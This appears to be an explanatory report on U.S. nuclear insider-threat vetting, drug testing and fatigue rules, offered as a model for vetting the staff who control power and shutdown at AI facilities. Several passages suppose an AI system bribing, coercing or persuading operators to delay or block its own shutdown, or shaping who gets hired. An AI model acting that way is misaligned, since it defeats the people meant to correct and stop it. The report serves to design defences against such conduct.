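# Nuclear fitness-for-duty and insider-threat vetting as a model for staff at AI facilities

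## Why would nuclear staff vetting be a model for AI facilities?

Nuclear power plants in the United States investigate, test and monitor everyone with unescorted access to equipment whose failure might release radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, writes the vetting rules and inspects how plants carry them out. The rules grew out of a fairly narrow worry that someone with authorized access might sabotage a reactor or help others do it. They may also be a model for AI facilities, the data centers and laboratories where companies train and run advanced AI models, if governments come to rely on their staff as a safeguard.

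Suppose a law required every AI facility to employ people, called mandated operators here, to control its electrical power, cooling, hardware and shutdown equipment. Software could advise them, but only they could replace a failed server, restart the cooling or open the breakers. The law would require these operators so that a misbehaving AI system would need their cooperation to keep running. But this would also give anyone who wanted the system to keep running, perhaps including the system itself, a reason to corrupt them.

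Legislators have begun to consider shutdown requirements, though not yet in quite this form. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. According to the office of Rep. Lieu, its sponsor, the bill would place this duty on the largest AI developers and give the government emergency power to order a shutdown after a serious incident.

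Someone has to carry out an order to shut down an AI system, and cutting its power from outside is difficult. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its deployer's control. They also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If cutting grid power is unreliable, more depends on the staff inside the facility, who can also reach the generators and batteries.

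### The argument and its assumptions

The case for copying the nuclear model runs as follows.

1. AI systems depend on people for physical upkeep. This is true today; that it will stay true for long is an assumption.
2. Mandated operators could withhold that upkeep, or shut the system down. This is an assumption about the law, the design of the site and what the operators would know.
3. The safeguard fails if someone bribes, coerces or persuades enough of the operators. This is close to true by definition, though "enough" could mean one person or ten.
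4. Nuclear plants have vetted people in comparable posts for decades. The decades are a matter of record, and the word "comparable" is an assumption.
5. Similar vetting would therefore make mandated operators harder to corrupt. This assumes both that the vetting works at reactors and that it would work against the particular pressures an AI facility might face.

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make its chips would destroy the system that sustains it. The AI might try to learn their work, but it would be relying on skills it had never tested. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, gives two estimates of when this dependence could end. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could run all the mines, factories, power plants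 and robots they need with no human input. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, puts the chance of that within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and she expects the intelligence to come. Lee is skeptical about their hands, energy efficiency and repair costs.

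They agree that before robots can do everything, there may be a period in which AI systems supply the knowledge and people do the physical work, wearing cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before full automation, though he believes it would take at least millions of people and hopes they would refuse. A technician with scarce skills can stop a machine by going home. If an AI supplies the skills, a manager can replace that technician with anyone willing to follow its instructions. Mandated operators would then get their leverage from the law and the locks on the doors, and hardly at all from what they know.

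Controlling one building also does not mean controlling an AI system. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown makes most sense against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that the authorities can identify, and they list the difficulty of locating an AI agent among the ways an order could fail. Mandated operators would face the same limit. They cannot stop a copy of the model running elsewhere, and they will stop the copy at their own facility only if they notice that something is wrong or someone tells them.

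### Bribery, coercion and persuasion

Bribery means offering an operator something of value, such as money, a job or medical treatment for a relative, in return for acting or failing to act. Coercion means threatening the operator with harm, such as violence against a family member or the exposure of a secret. Persuasion means changing what the operator believes or wants, without payment or threat, so that helping seems right or at least harmless. It includes honest argument, flattery, friendship and deceit, such as a forged instruction that an operator follows without knowingly betraying anyone.

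Each of these can come from an AI system acting for itself or from people acting for it. The system might use whatever access it has to money, information and conversation. The people might include an executive who would lose a fortune if the system were shut down, a foreign intelligence service that has stolen access to it, or someone who believes it has a right to keep running. Whether the nuclear rules are designed to catch any of this is a separate question from how likely it is and what experiments show about AI influence over people.

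Nuclear vetting is partly a model for AI facilities when the person recruiting an insider is human. The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), a guide for plant owners, describes motives ranging from a disgruntled employee acting alone to outside pressure such as extortion. An operator who takes a bribe from a human agent of an AI system would look much like any other bribed operator to a background investigator.

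### Whom the nuclear rules cover

Licensed operators are the nuclear staff who most resemble mandated operators. *Operators' Licenses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who performs the function of a reactor operator to hold a personal license from the NRC. It defines "controls" as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). An operator may manipulate the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. Trainees may manipulate the controls only under direction and with a licensed person present.

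A Code of Federal Regulations provision for newer kinds of reactor license also puts the duty on the company, which may not let anyone outside the authorized classes of operator manipulate the controls. This is probably the closest legal precedent for mandated operators, since it reserves the controls for specific people. Its purpose is different, though, because licensing checks health and competence. Before the NRC approves a first license, it must find that the applicant is healthy enough for the job and has passed a written examination and an operating test. The vetting rules cover whether the applicant might take a bribe.

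Nuclear vetting rules apply to places as well as jobs, so they cover many people who work outside the control room. *Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes a protected area as one enclosed by physical barriers, with access controlled by the plant. A vital area contains equipment whose failure or destruction could endanger the public through radiation, or equipment needed to protect the public after such a failure. Anyone who enters these areas without an escort, including contractors and vendors, needs permission for unescorted access. An AI facility could define similar areas around its breakers, cooling controls and shutdown equipment. It would then have to vet cleaners and visiting electricians as well as the mandated operators.

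Three overlapping programs do the work:

- Access authorization decides who may have unescorted access and who keeps it, on the strength of background investigations, psychological assessment and continuing review.
- Fitness for duty deals with drugs, alcohol, fatigue and anything else that might impair a person at work.
- The insider mitigation program joins these two with cybersecurity and physical protection, so that a person who passes the checks and then turns has less chance of doing serious damage.

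All three guard against the insider, a person with authorized access who uses it to do harm or help someone else do harm. The NRC classifies insiders by what they do, regardless of motive. Roundtree and Chalk's *Glossary of Security Terms for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2017) defines an active insider as someone with unescorted access who, inside the protected area, takes direct action to assist an attack. Its examples include joining in the planning, opening a door with a valid key card, creating a diversion and impeding the response. An active violent insider takes direct action to harm equipment, guards or other staff, to stop the equipment from working or the people from defending and recovering the plant. Drawing guards or operators away from their normal protective work also counts. A passive insider gives information about the plant's layout, designs, strategies or capabilities to someone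 with no need to know it.

These categories apply reasonably well to an AI facility. An operator who sabotages a remote shutdown switch is an active violent insider in the NRC's sense, even if no one gets hurt, because damaging plant components is enough to qualify. An operator who invents reasons to delay a shutdown crew is an active insider. The passive category fits less well, because an operator might explain the shutdown procedure to an AI system while discussing routine maintenance, without realizing they had helped anyone.

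### From tampering notices to the 2009 rule

The NRC developed this system slowly, largely in response to incidents. Its notice to plants, *Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979), describes two employees at the Surry power station in Virginia whom a jury had convicted of damaging a facility that supplies electricity. The judge had rejected other charges, including breaking and entering, mainly because the company had authorized both men to enter vital areas unescorted. The Texas Observer (1981) reported that the pair said they had acted to dramatize safety problems at the plant, a motive closer to persuasion than to bribery.

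Four years later, the NRC notice *Operational Response to Events Concerning Deliberate Acts Directed Against Plant Equipment* (1983) described events at two plants. At one, somebody had apparently repositioned instrument valves on purpose, tripping a pump that feeds water to the steam generators. The owner thought a labor dispute might explain it. At the other, an operator on a 1 a.m. tour found a closed valve on the pipe supplying the high-pressure emergency injection pumps. Staff had checked that it was open at about 4:30 the previous afternoon. The chain and padlock meant to hold it open were gone, and with the valve closed the emergency system could not have worked. The NRC wrote that neither plant was fully prepared to follow up, but its notice required no specific action.

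In the same year, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Additional Improvements Needed in Physical Security at Nuclear Powerplants* that the NRC required every plant to protect itself against sabotage by insiders but had set no criteria for ensuring the integrity of employees. The NRC published its access authorization rule in 1991, according to its *Access Authorization Programs*. A further notice on tampering and vandalism followed in 1996.

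The NRC moved faster after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It sent plants an advisory about access within three days and another in October, and in February 2002 it ordered plants to adopt some of these measures. An order in January 2003 tightened access authorization, and two more in April 2003 covered the training of security staff and the attacks that plants must be ready to meet. The second April order also specifically required plants to address the insider threat. By October 2004 the NRC had approved revised security plans for every plant. It keeps the details secret, but it says the results include broader, faster and more thorough background investigations.

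The NRC (2009) then turned the orders into permanent regulation, updating security requirements that had gone largely unrevised for nearly thirty years. The rule made plants share vetting information with one another and recheck the criminal and credit histories of everyone with unescorted access. It expanded behavioral observation, in which trained staff watch for and report worrying conduct by colleagues, and required psychological reassessment every five years for certain critical jobs. It also extended access authorization to people who could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means. This last change may be the most useful precedent for AI facilities, where a network administrator can do a great deal of damage without going near the equipment.

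In *Insider Mitigation Program for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Mark Resner, a technical lead on the NRC's insider guidance, concludes from this history that such programs are more effective when their standards are based in law and an independent body can inspect for compliance. This is a regulator's judgment of its own method, and Resner gives no measurements to support it. The record before 1991 does at least show what a general duty without criteria looked like.

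### A persuader inside the fence

The NRC requires plants to design their protection around a "design basis threat", a list of attacks set out in *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The list includes well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed", with automatic weapons, explosives and knowledgeable help from inside. It also includes bombs carried by land vehicles and boats, a cyber attack and "an internal threat". Roundtree and Chalk define an adversary as an individual without unescorted access who tries to get in, or to reach the site's critical systems, to commit sabotage. Fitness-for-duty rules also cover employees who mean no harm but are drunk, drugged or exhausted.

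Nobody wrote the nuclear rules to guard against an AI system that could persuade the staff who work with it every day. A human recruiter has to find an operator and make contact without being noticed, and may leave traces such as unexplained money or an odd new friendship. An AI system that helps run a facility has a legitimate reason to talk to its operators on every shift, and it could learn what each of them worries about. A background investigation covers only the period before these conversations begin. Behavioral observation depends on colleagues noticing a change in someone, and those colleagues would be talking to the same system.

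A corrupted insider's task may also be easier at an AI facility. To damage a reactor, an insider normally has to take some action, such as closing a valve, opening a door or disabling an alarm. A mandated operator whom an AI system has won over may only need to leave a breaker alone for another hour while appearing to double-check the order.

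## How does a person get and keep access to a reactor?

The owner of a nuclear plant decides who may enter it without an escort, following steps the NRC sets in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56). The owner may hire contractors to do much of the checking, but only the owner may grant access. It must have "high assurance" that the people it admits are trustworthy and reliable, and that they pose no unreasonable risk, including a risk of sabotage. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "high assurance". In practice, a plant meets the standard by completing the required checks and having an official weigh the results.

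### Who needs authorization

Most people who go through the process want to enter a protected or vital area unescorted. The plant must also vet the guards and others who defend it, and the staff who review applications for access. Section 73.56(b)(1)(ii) also covers anyone whose duties let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. The NRC added this group in 2009. It includes an engineer who changes a pump's settings from home, even if the engineer works for a contractor and has never visited the site.

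The check on remote staff is a little weaker, though. If the plant does not expect someone to have unescorted access, it only has to get their criminal history from a state or local court or agency where they lived. Everyone else gives fingerprints for an FBI check. An AI facility with many remote administrators would probably want the FBI check for all of them. The clause applies only to individuals. An AI system that could change the same settings would have no employment history to check, so the cybersecurity program would presumably have to cover it.

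### From application to decision

The applicant first signs a consent to the investigation and to sharing the results with other plants. The plant must tell applicants that they can review the information it collects and correct mistakes. They can withdraw consent at any time, but this ends the application, and other plants can see that they withdrew and why. Refusing consent, falsifying a personal history or hiding an earlier denial of access is sufficient cause for the plant to reject the applicant.

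Next the plant confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. At a minimum, it must check that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and, for a foreign national, that the claimed immigration status is correct.

Investigators then question present and former employers on a "best effort" basis. They cover the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant's eighteenth birthday if that is shorter. For the most recent year, they must contact every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, they need to contact only the employer the applicant claims to have worked for longest in each calendar month. They also find out what the applicant did while unemployed. If an employer has not answered after three business days, the investigator records this and confirms the job with someone else.

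The credit check goes further back, covering the applicant's full credit history, and includes a search for signs of fraud such as a misused Social Security number. Investigators also ask references about the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. The references cannot be close relatives or members of the applicant's household. This rule excludes the people most likely to slant their answers in the applicant's favor, but they are also the most likely to know about a new debt or a threatening phone call. The plant's reviewing official must evaluate the applicant's entire criminal record, however old the offenses.

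A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assesses every new applicant, partly with a standardized test for signs of personality disturbance or mental illness that might make someone untrustworthy or unreliable. A clinician sets a threshold in advance for each scale of the test, and anyone whose scores raise a concern has a clinical interview. Applicants for jobs in the critical group have the interview whatever they score. Because the test looks for disorder, an applicant who was merely lonely or easily flattered would normally pass.

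The critical group includes reactor operators and senior reactor operators, armed guards, alarm station operators, security managers and instructors, and people who search for weapons and explosives. It also includes anyone who can grant access, and anyone who has access to the plant's digital systems, knows them extensively or has administrative control over them. The NRC treats non-licensed operators as no less critical than licensed ones. They run plant systems under a licensed operator's direction and work mostly outside the control room, so they are probably the closest nuclear match for technicians who work on a data center floor.

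The reviewing official then decides whether to grant access. The official must evaluate all the required information before granting it, and may rely on that information for only thirty days, but can refuse access as soon as something disqualifying turns up. Section 73.56 does not list disqualifying crimes, debts or test scores, so two careful officials could reach different decisions from the same file.

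### Keeping access

A person remains under review for as long as they have access. A supervisor reviews each person's behavior, trustworthiness and reliability at least once a year, and must interview anyone they have not seen enough of to form an informed opinion. Everyone also takes yearly refresher training in behavioral observation.

People must also promptly report their own arrests, criminal charges and required court appearances to the plant, but not parking or speeding tickets. The reviewing official must reconsider a person's access on the day their report arrives.

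The plant rechecks everyone's criminal record and credit history at least every five years, or every three for the critical group. A psychologist or psychiatrist must also reassess the critical group every five years. The criminal and credit checks must be done within thirty days of each other, presumably so the official can consider them together. If the plant misses a deadline, it must withdraw the person's access until it completes the overdue check or reassessment.

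A person allowed into the plant needs separate approval to enter its vital areas unescorted. The plant keeps a list of approved people for each vital area, and only people who still need to work there may be on it. The manager or supervisor who directs their work must re-approve the list at least every 31 days. An AI facility could easily copy this system, which would limit the number of people worth bribing.

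Someone who leaves and comes back can sometimes regain access without repeating the whole process. After an absence of thirty days or less, the plant needs only new consent, a personal history and an identity check. After an absence of up to a year, it can reinstate the person first and finish checking recent employment within five business days. A longer absence also requires a new psychological assessment, and after three years the whole process begins again. These shortcuts suit contractors who move from plant to plant, but a contractor recruited by an adversary during a month away could return with very little new vetting.

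### An operator's first five years

Suppose a woman named Elena applied for a reactor operator's job on January 4, 2021. (She would also need an NRC license, issued through a separate process, to work the controls.) She had left the Navy in August 2019 and worked at a paper mill until June 2020. She was unemployed that summer and worked at a hardware store for six weeks in the fall.

The investigator had to contact both the mill and the store, because Elena had worked at both within the year before she applied. The investigator also had to find out how she had spent the summer. The store had closed, so after three business days without an answer, the investigator confirmed that job with a former coworker. For 2018 and 2019, the investigator only had to ask the Navy and the mill. Elena had also tended bar for two weeks in November 2019, but the investigator didn't have to check that job because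 the mill had employed her for the whole month.

The plant completed her credit and FBI checks on January 20. The credit report showed a repossessed car, and the FBI check showed a misdemeanor conviction from when she was nineteen. Her test scores were ordinary, but a psychologist interviewed her on January 22 because reactor operators are in the critical group. She passed an exam on behavioral observation. The reviewing official decided that the repossession and the conviction were weak evidence of what she was like now, and granted access on February 5.

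In July 2022 police arrested Elena after a fight at a wedding. She told her supervisor the next morning, and the reviewing official had to reconsider her access that day. The official withdrew it, then restored it twelve days later when prosecutors dropped the case. The plant could not record the temporary withdrawal as a denial, and it had to remove the episode from her access record once the review ended in her favor. If she had not reported the arrest, and no colleague had heard about the fight, the plant might not have learned of the arrest for another eighteen months.

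The plant had to recheck her criminal record and credit history by January 20, 2024. This was the first scheduled check likely to show any gambling debts she had run up in 2022. A psychologist had to reassess her by January 22, 2026. Over the five years, her supervisor reviewed her annually, and a manager re-approved her place on the vital-area lists nearly sixty times.

Leaving the arrest aside, the plant had to consult outside records about Elena only once in those five years. The rest of the time, it relied on her honesty and what the people around her noticed.

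### Checks on the vetting itself

Bribing a reviewing official, who grants access, could be more useful than bribing an operator, because the official can let in several people. Reviewing officials therefore go through the full process and belong to the critical group. The psychologists who assess applicants, and anyone who handles the files or manages the databases, must pass a similar investigation. Outside screeners face a shorter one, covering identity, local criminal record, credit, reputation and three years of employment history.

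An AI facility would need an extra precaution here, because a company that used its own AI system to sort applications would give that system some influence over who could shut it down.

Plants also share information about people who seek or hold access. An applicant turned down by one plant may not enter any other, even with an escort, until they complete that plant's full initial process. If a plant discovers something damaging about a person who also has access elsewhere, it must tell the other plant's reviewing official the same day.

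A plant that denies or revokes access must give its reasons, accept further information and, if the person asks, arrange an "impartial and independent internal management review". The person has no access in the meantime. On written request, the plant must also hand over the information behind its decision, though it may conceal who supplied it. These rules protect people against a careless investigator, but less so against a company that wants to get rid of them, because the review stays inside the company.

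Each plant must audit its entire program about every 24 months. Vetting services that contractors perform off site, or without the plant's daily supervision, need an audit about every 12 months. The auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, and contracts must allow unannounced audits.

### The June 2026 proposal

The NRC (2026) proposed on June 26 to relax many of these requirements, in a package that also covers drug testing, armed guards and cybersecurity. It was responding to Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to rewrite its regulations and, in security, to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC estimates that the whole package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, depending on the discount rate. Almost all of the savings would go to industry.

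The proposal is not yet in force, and the NRC appears not to have issued a final security rule by early December. In February the NRC planned to publish the final rule on November 23 (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but in July it extended the comment period. A May timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, gave a later date of January 11, 2027. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had just finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which was a different rule. A final security rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and plants would have 180 days from publication to comply.

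The table compares the current requirements with the proposed ones. The last column applies to plants that sign up for continuous arrest notices from the government.

| Requirement | In force | Proposed | Proposed, with arrest notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record update | Every 5 years; every 3 for the critical group | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
| Repeat credit check | Every 5 years; every 3 for the critical group | None | None |
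| Psychological reassessment of the critical group | Every 5 years | Every 5 years | Every 5 years |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year, but only if the supervisor rarely sees the person | Same |
| Re-approval of vital-area lists | Every 31 days | Every 31 days | Every 6 months |
| Audit of the plant's program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months | Every 36 months |
| Audit of off-site contractors | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 24 months |

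The arrest notices would come from a program such as the FBI's Rap Back service, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Background. It automatically notifies subscribers of new criminal activity by anyone whose fingerprints they have already submitted for a check. This is clearly a better way to learn about arrests than checking every three or five years, and Elena's plant would have heard about the wedding without relying on her to report it. It is harder to see why the notices should justify checking the vital-area lists less often, since those lists record who still needs to enter a particular room, and an arrest notice has no bearing on that.

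The NRC writes that operating experience has shown repeat credit checks to "add little value", and it expects criminal updates and behavioral observation to reveal problems more effectively. Its explanation gives no figures, so it is difficult to tell whether the checks are useless or aimed at a rare problem. Elena's plant would not have had to look at her finances again after January 2021, a gap that matters mainly because of the risk of bribery. In its discussion of access authorization, the NRC also does not explain why the critical group should have criminal updates every five years instead of every three.

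The change to supervisors' reviews is easier to defend. A supervisor who works beside someone every day probably learns little from filling in an annual form, and the yearly review would continue for people supervisors seldom see. But the form does make busy supervisors think about each person once a year.

The proposed change from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance" may make very little difference. The commissioners who head the NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent, and that the agency should not regulate security with a "zero risk" mentality. The new wording would align the text with that decision.

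The proposal would also let new plants start full vetting later, before workers first load fuel into the reactor rather than before fuel enters the protected area. The NRC reasons that fresh fuel does not become more dangerous while it sits on site, and it had already allowed this delay at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2021. This reasoning may not apply to AI facilities, where someone could tamper with a shutdown switch during construction, before the first model runs.

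Criticism of the package has mostly been about guards and attackers. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in the group's statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the "clear objective" was to save reactor owners money. He objected especially to letting plants rely entirely on local police for armed response. Neither this statement nor his longer essay in September discusses credit checks or supervisors' reviews. Commenters had eight NRC proposals open to them in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

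The NRC argues that plants can safely audit themselves less often partly because its own inspectors will still oversee them. But Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that the agency has cut resources for routine physical and cyber security inspections, in some cases by more than half. If he is right, both the plants and the NRC would be doing less checking.

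In a public comment for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, Miranda McGuire defended the package, writing that its flexible framework handles security for advanced reactors responsibly without unnecessarily limiting their use.

The NRC has asked the public whether relaxed requirements based on the record of existing reactors should also apply to new owners, who may have no such record. AI facilities would be in the same position as the new owners. The case for dropping a check is that it has found little over years of use, and no AI facility has that much experience with mandated operators.

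### Plants with no achievable target

Some new reactors may qualify for a lighter program under § 73.120 in the eCFR, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. The rationale is that operators need to know less about their staff if none of them could cause a serious release of radiation.

Under the June proposal, an owner would show this by analyzing the plant's "target sets", the combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a radioactive release. A target set is achievable if the attackers in the NRC's design basis threat could defeat it, nobody could then repair or contain the damage in time, and the resulting radiation would exceed specified dose limits. To qualify for the lighter program, an owner would have to show that the reactor's design alone makes every target set unachievable, without counting on guards, alarms or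 anything its operators might do.

Staff at such a plant do not have to undergo psychological assessment. The owner still investigates their backgrounds, including their credit and FBI records, and they must report arrests and colleagues' worrying conduct. A reviewing official reconsiders each person's access every year, but the FBI check needs updating only every ten years. Staff do not need full training in behavioral observation, and the NRC suggests that a campaign like "If you see something, say something" could replace it.

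The program is now open only to reactors under Part 53, the licensing framework the NRC issued for advanced reactors in March 2026. The proposal would extend it to plants with older kinds of license. Few existing reactors seem likely to qualify, because the NRC expects its new security alternatives to suit mainly designs that are not cooled by ordinary water.

A similar exemption could make sense for some AI facilities, such as one with an automatic shutdown that no employee can block. But an owner claiming the nuclear exemption may not count on operators' actions, so the exemption would not fit an AI facility that relies on legally required operators to keep a dangerous system under control.

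## What do fitness-for-duty rules and behavioral observation detect?

Between background checks, nuclear plants learn about their staff mainly from drug and alcohol tests and from behavioral observation, in which staff report on one another. The fitness-for-duty rules in 10 CFR Part 26 govern the tests. Both these rules and the access authorization rules cover behavioral observation, so plants rely on the same people to notice drunk colleagues and insider threats. There is some evidence that staff notice drunkenness, but very little on whether they notice insider threats.

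### What Part 26 requires

According to NRC guidance, a fitness-for-duty program must give reasonable assurance that staff are trustworthy and reliable "as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse", and that no drug, illness or other condition impairs their work. It must also keep the workplace free of illegal drugs and alcohol, find unfit people early, and manage fatigue. Part 26 treats staying off drugs as a sign of trustworthiness and leaves the rest of a person's character to the access authorization rules.

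Condon, Mirick and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Monitoring Program*, a study for the NRC, list five occasions for testing:

- Pre-access tests come before a person gains or regains access.
- Random tests come without warning, and each year a plant must carry out enough of them to equal at least half its workforce.
- For-cause tests follow behavior that suggests substance abuse.
- Post-event tests follow certain safety or security events.
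- Follow-up tests check that someone with a past problem is still abstaining.

A physician called a medical review officer considers whether a positive laboratory result has a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. The person can also ask a second laboratory to retest the specimen. Under section 26.75, a first confirmed positive ends a person's access for at least 14 days, and a second ends it for at least five years. Anyone who cheats on a test or refuses to take one loses access permanently, according to the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023). The penalty for deception is therefore much harsher than for a first positive test, which makes sense if the main purpose of testing is to find out who can be trusted.

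The rules are lenient toward people who take someone else's prescription drugs. If a person admits that this explains their drug test result, the test counts as positive only when the medical review officer also finds clinical signs of abuse. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would drop that condition.

A plant must tell the NRC within 24 hours if a licensed operator, a supervisor or someone who runs the testing program violates the fitness-for-duty policy. Condon and colleagues write that operators, supervisors and security officers normally commit very few violations a year, so a substantial increase might be a concern. The June proposal would limit the 24-hour rule for supervisors to those who direct guards or work on safety or security equipment.

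### What the tests find

The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants to send the NRC each calendar year's test results before the following March. According to NRC figures for 2021, 149 of the 38,828 plant employees tested (0.38 percent) were positive, as were 951 of the 75,380 contractors (1.26 percent). The NRC counts refusals to test as positives. Marijuana was the most common finding in both groups. Alcohol accounted for 41 percent of employees' positives and 12 percent of contractors', while refusals accounted for 5 percent of employees' and 21 percent of contractors'.

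The contractors' overall rate was 3.3 times the employees' rate, but this probably exaggerates the difference. More of the contractors' tests are likely to be pre-access tests, because contractors come and go, and people fail those tests more often. The NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* reports that 1.41 percent of pre-access tests and 0.39 percent of random tests were positive that year. The NRC puts the contractors' rate at two to three times the employees' rate across pre-access and random testing. That difference is still large, and it matters for AI facilities that plan to bring in outside technicians.

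Nuclear workers seem to test positive less often than workers in other dangerous jobs. Safety+Health's *On-the-job drug tests show ‘disturbing’ rise in fentanyl use* gives a drug positivity rate of 2.3 percent in 2024 for American workers in safety-sensitive jobs with federally required testing. The nuclear rate for 2021 was just under 1 percent for employees and contractors combined, even with alcohol and refusals included. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the mix of tests may too.

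A low rate could mean that few nuclear workers use drugs, that testing deters them, or that users know how to pass. The NRC states that about 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are identified attempts to cheat, which suggests that at least some users try to avoid detection. Most of these attempts involve a specimen that did not come from the person's body, such as synthetic urine. People can substitute a specimen because they usually provide it inside a privacy enclosure.

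Earlier NRC figures are slightly higher. Plants identified 305 attempts in 2017 and, according to draft data, 264 in 2022, and the attempts' share of violations ranged from 29 to 35 percent. Contractors made at least 93 percent of the attempts every year. Between two-thirds and four-fifths came at pre-access testing, when applicants know a test is coming and have time to prepare. These figures include only failed attempts, because a successful one is recorded as a negative result.

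The proposal would let plants use oral fluid for any drug test, not only when they suspect cheating. A collector can watch someone give an oral sample without embarrassing them, so substituting another sample would be much harder. But many drugs remain detectable in saliva for less time than in urine, so plants might catch more cheats but fewer people who used a drug several days earlier. This looks like a good tradeoff for a program whose main concerns are honesty and present impairment.

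Plants also test the laboratories by submitting at least ten samples of known content each quarter, disguised as ordinary specimens. According to the NRC, this exposes unsatisfactory work every year. In April 2022, for example, a laboratory missed an opioid in one of these samples because a data entry operator had selected the wrong set of tests, a mistake that might otherwise have passed for a negative result.

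### The odds of a random test

At a 50 percent testing rate, a plant carries out half as many random tests each year as it has staff, but fewer than half the staff are tested because some are picked more than once. Suppose the plant draws names every week, and each draw is independent of the last. It must then pick about one person in 104 each week. The chance that a particular person is not picked in any of the year's 52 draws is (103/104)⁵², or about 61 percent. The chance that Elena, the imaginary operator who started work in 2021, would have reached 2026 without a random test is (103/104)²⁶⁰, or about 8 percent.

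A drug user can also be tested and still pass. Suppose someone uses a drug every Saturday, the drug stays detectable for three days, and tests are equally likely on any day of the week. Only three-sevenths of the tests would detect it. The table gives the results for the current testing rate and for the lower rate the NRC has proposed for most plant employees.

| Annual random rate | No random test in one year | No random test in five years | Saturday user caught within one year | Saturday user caught within five years |
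|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 19% | 66% |
| 25% | 78% | 29% | 10% | 41% |

Random testing is thus slow to detect even a regular user, and most of its value probably comes from deterrence. Even a modest chance of being caught can deter someone who might lose their job over weekend drug use.

The NRC justifies the lower rate with about 35 years of data in which employees tested positive much less often than contractors and rarely tried to cheat. The data reasonably support testing employees less than contractors, whose rate would stay at 50 percent. They are weaker evidence that employees would behave as well with half as much testing, because the people in the data knew the testing rate.

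Licensed operators, security personnel, staff of the testing program and supervisors who direct safety or security work would also stay at 50 percent. Non-licensed operators, the nearest match for data center technicians, are not on that list, even though they belong to the critical group. An AI company that copied the new rates without considering this omission might halve the testing of the people who can reach its breakers.

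Random testing works less well on people who stay only briefly. A contractor who works at a plant for ten weeks faces ten weekly draws and has about a 91 percent chance of leaving without a random test. For such a worker, detection depends almost entirely on the pre-access test, which is also the test people most often try to cheat.

Small crews pose another problem, because their members can work out when a test is likely. With six people and a 50 percent rate, a plant needs three tests a year. If the plant only does the minimum and the third test comes in August, the crew know there won't be another until January. If only two tests have taken place by December, they know that another is due.

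The proposal would require plants with crews this small to join a pool. An outside administrator would combine their workers with those of other plants and draw names from the whole group throughout the year. In a large pool, a crew of six would still average three tests a year, but about 5 percent of such crews would have none and about 8 percent would have six or more. A crew tested in August therefore couldn't predict whether it would be tested in September. The Department of Transportation has used this method for years with self-employed truck drivers, and it would suit AI facilities, some of which might need only a handful of mandated operators on each shift.

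### Hours of work

Section 26.205 limits the hours of operators, guards, maintenance workers and certain others whose mistakes could affect safety or security. They may work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have at least 10 hours off between shifts, and an unbroken 34 hours off in any nine days. The plant must also either keep their average to no more than 54 hours a week over up to six weeks, or give them a minimum number of days off, which depends on the job and shift length.

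A plant can waive the limits in some circumstances, after a supervisor assesses the person face to face. The NRC reports that waivers have been few and have declined since the requirements took effect in 2009. It proposes to stop collecting annual fatigue reports, though plants would still keep the records. It also proposes to allow alternative limits for up to 60 days when a storm, an epidemic or a local infrastructure failure keeps staff on site.

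According to NRC guidance, the fatigue rules are not needed to judge whether someone is trustworthy. They could still help staff at an AI facility resist manipulation, because an operator in the fifteenth hour of a shift is more likely to accept a forged instruction or let someone else decide whether an alarm is worth investigating.

### Watching colleagues

Section 26.33 requires trained people to watch for signs of drug use or dealing, drinking on duty, and impairment from fatigue or any other cause that might create a danger. Section 73.56(f) extends this to any behavior that may pose an unreasonable risk, including a possible threat to commit sabotage. Everyone with unescorted access both observes others and is observed by them. The requirement also covers remote staff, though colleagues probably can't observe them closely.

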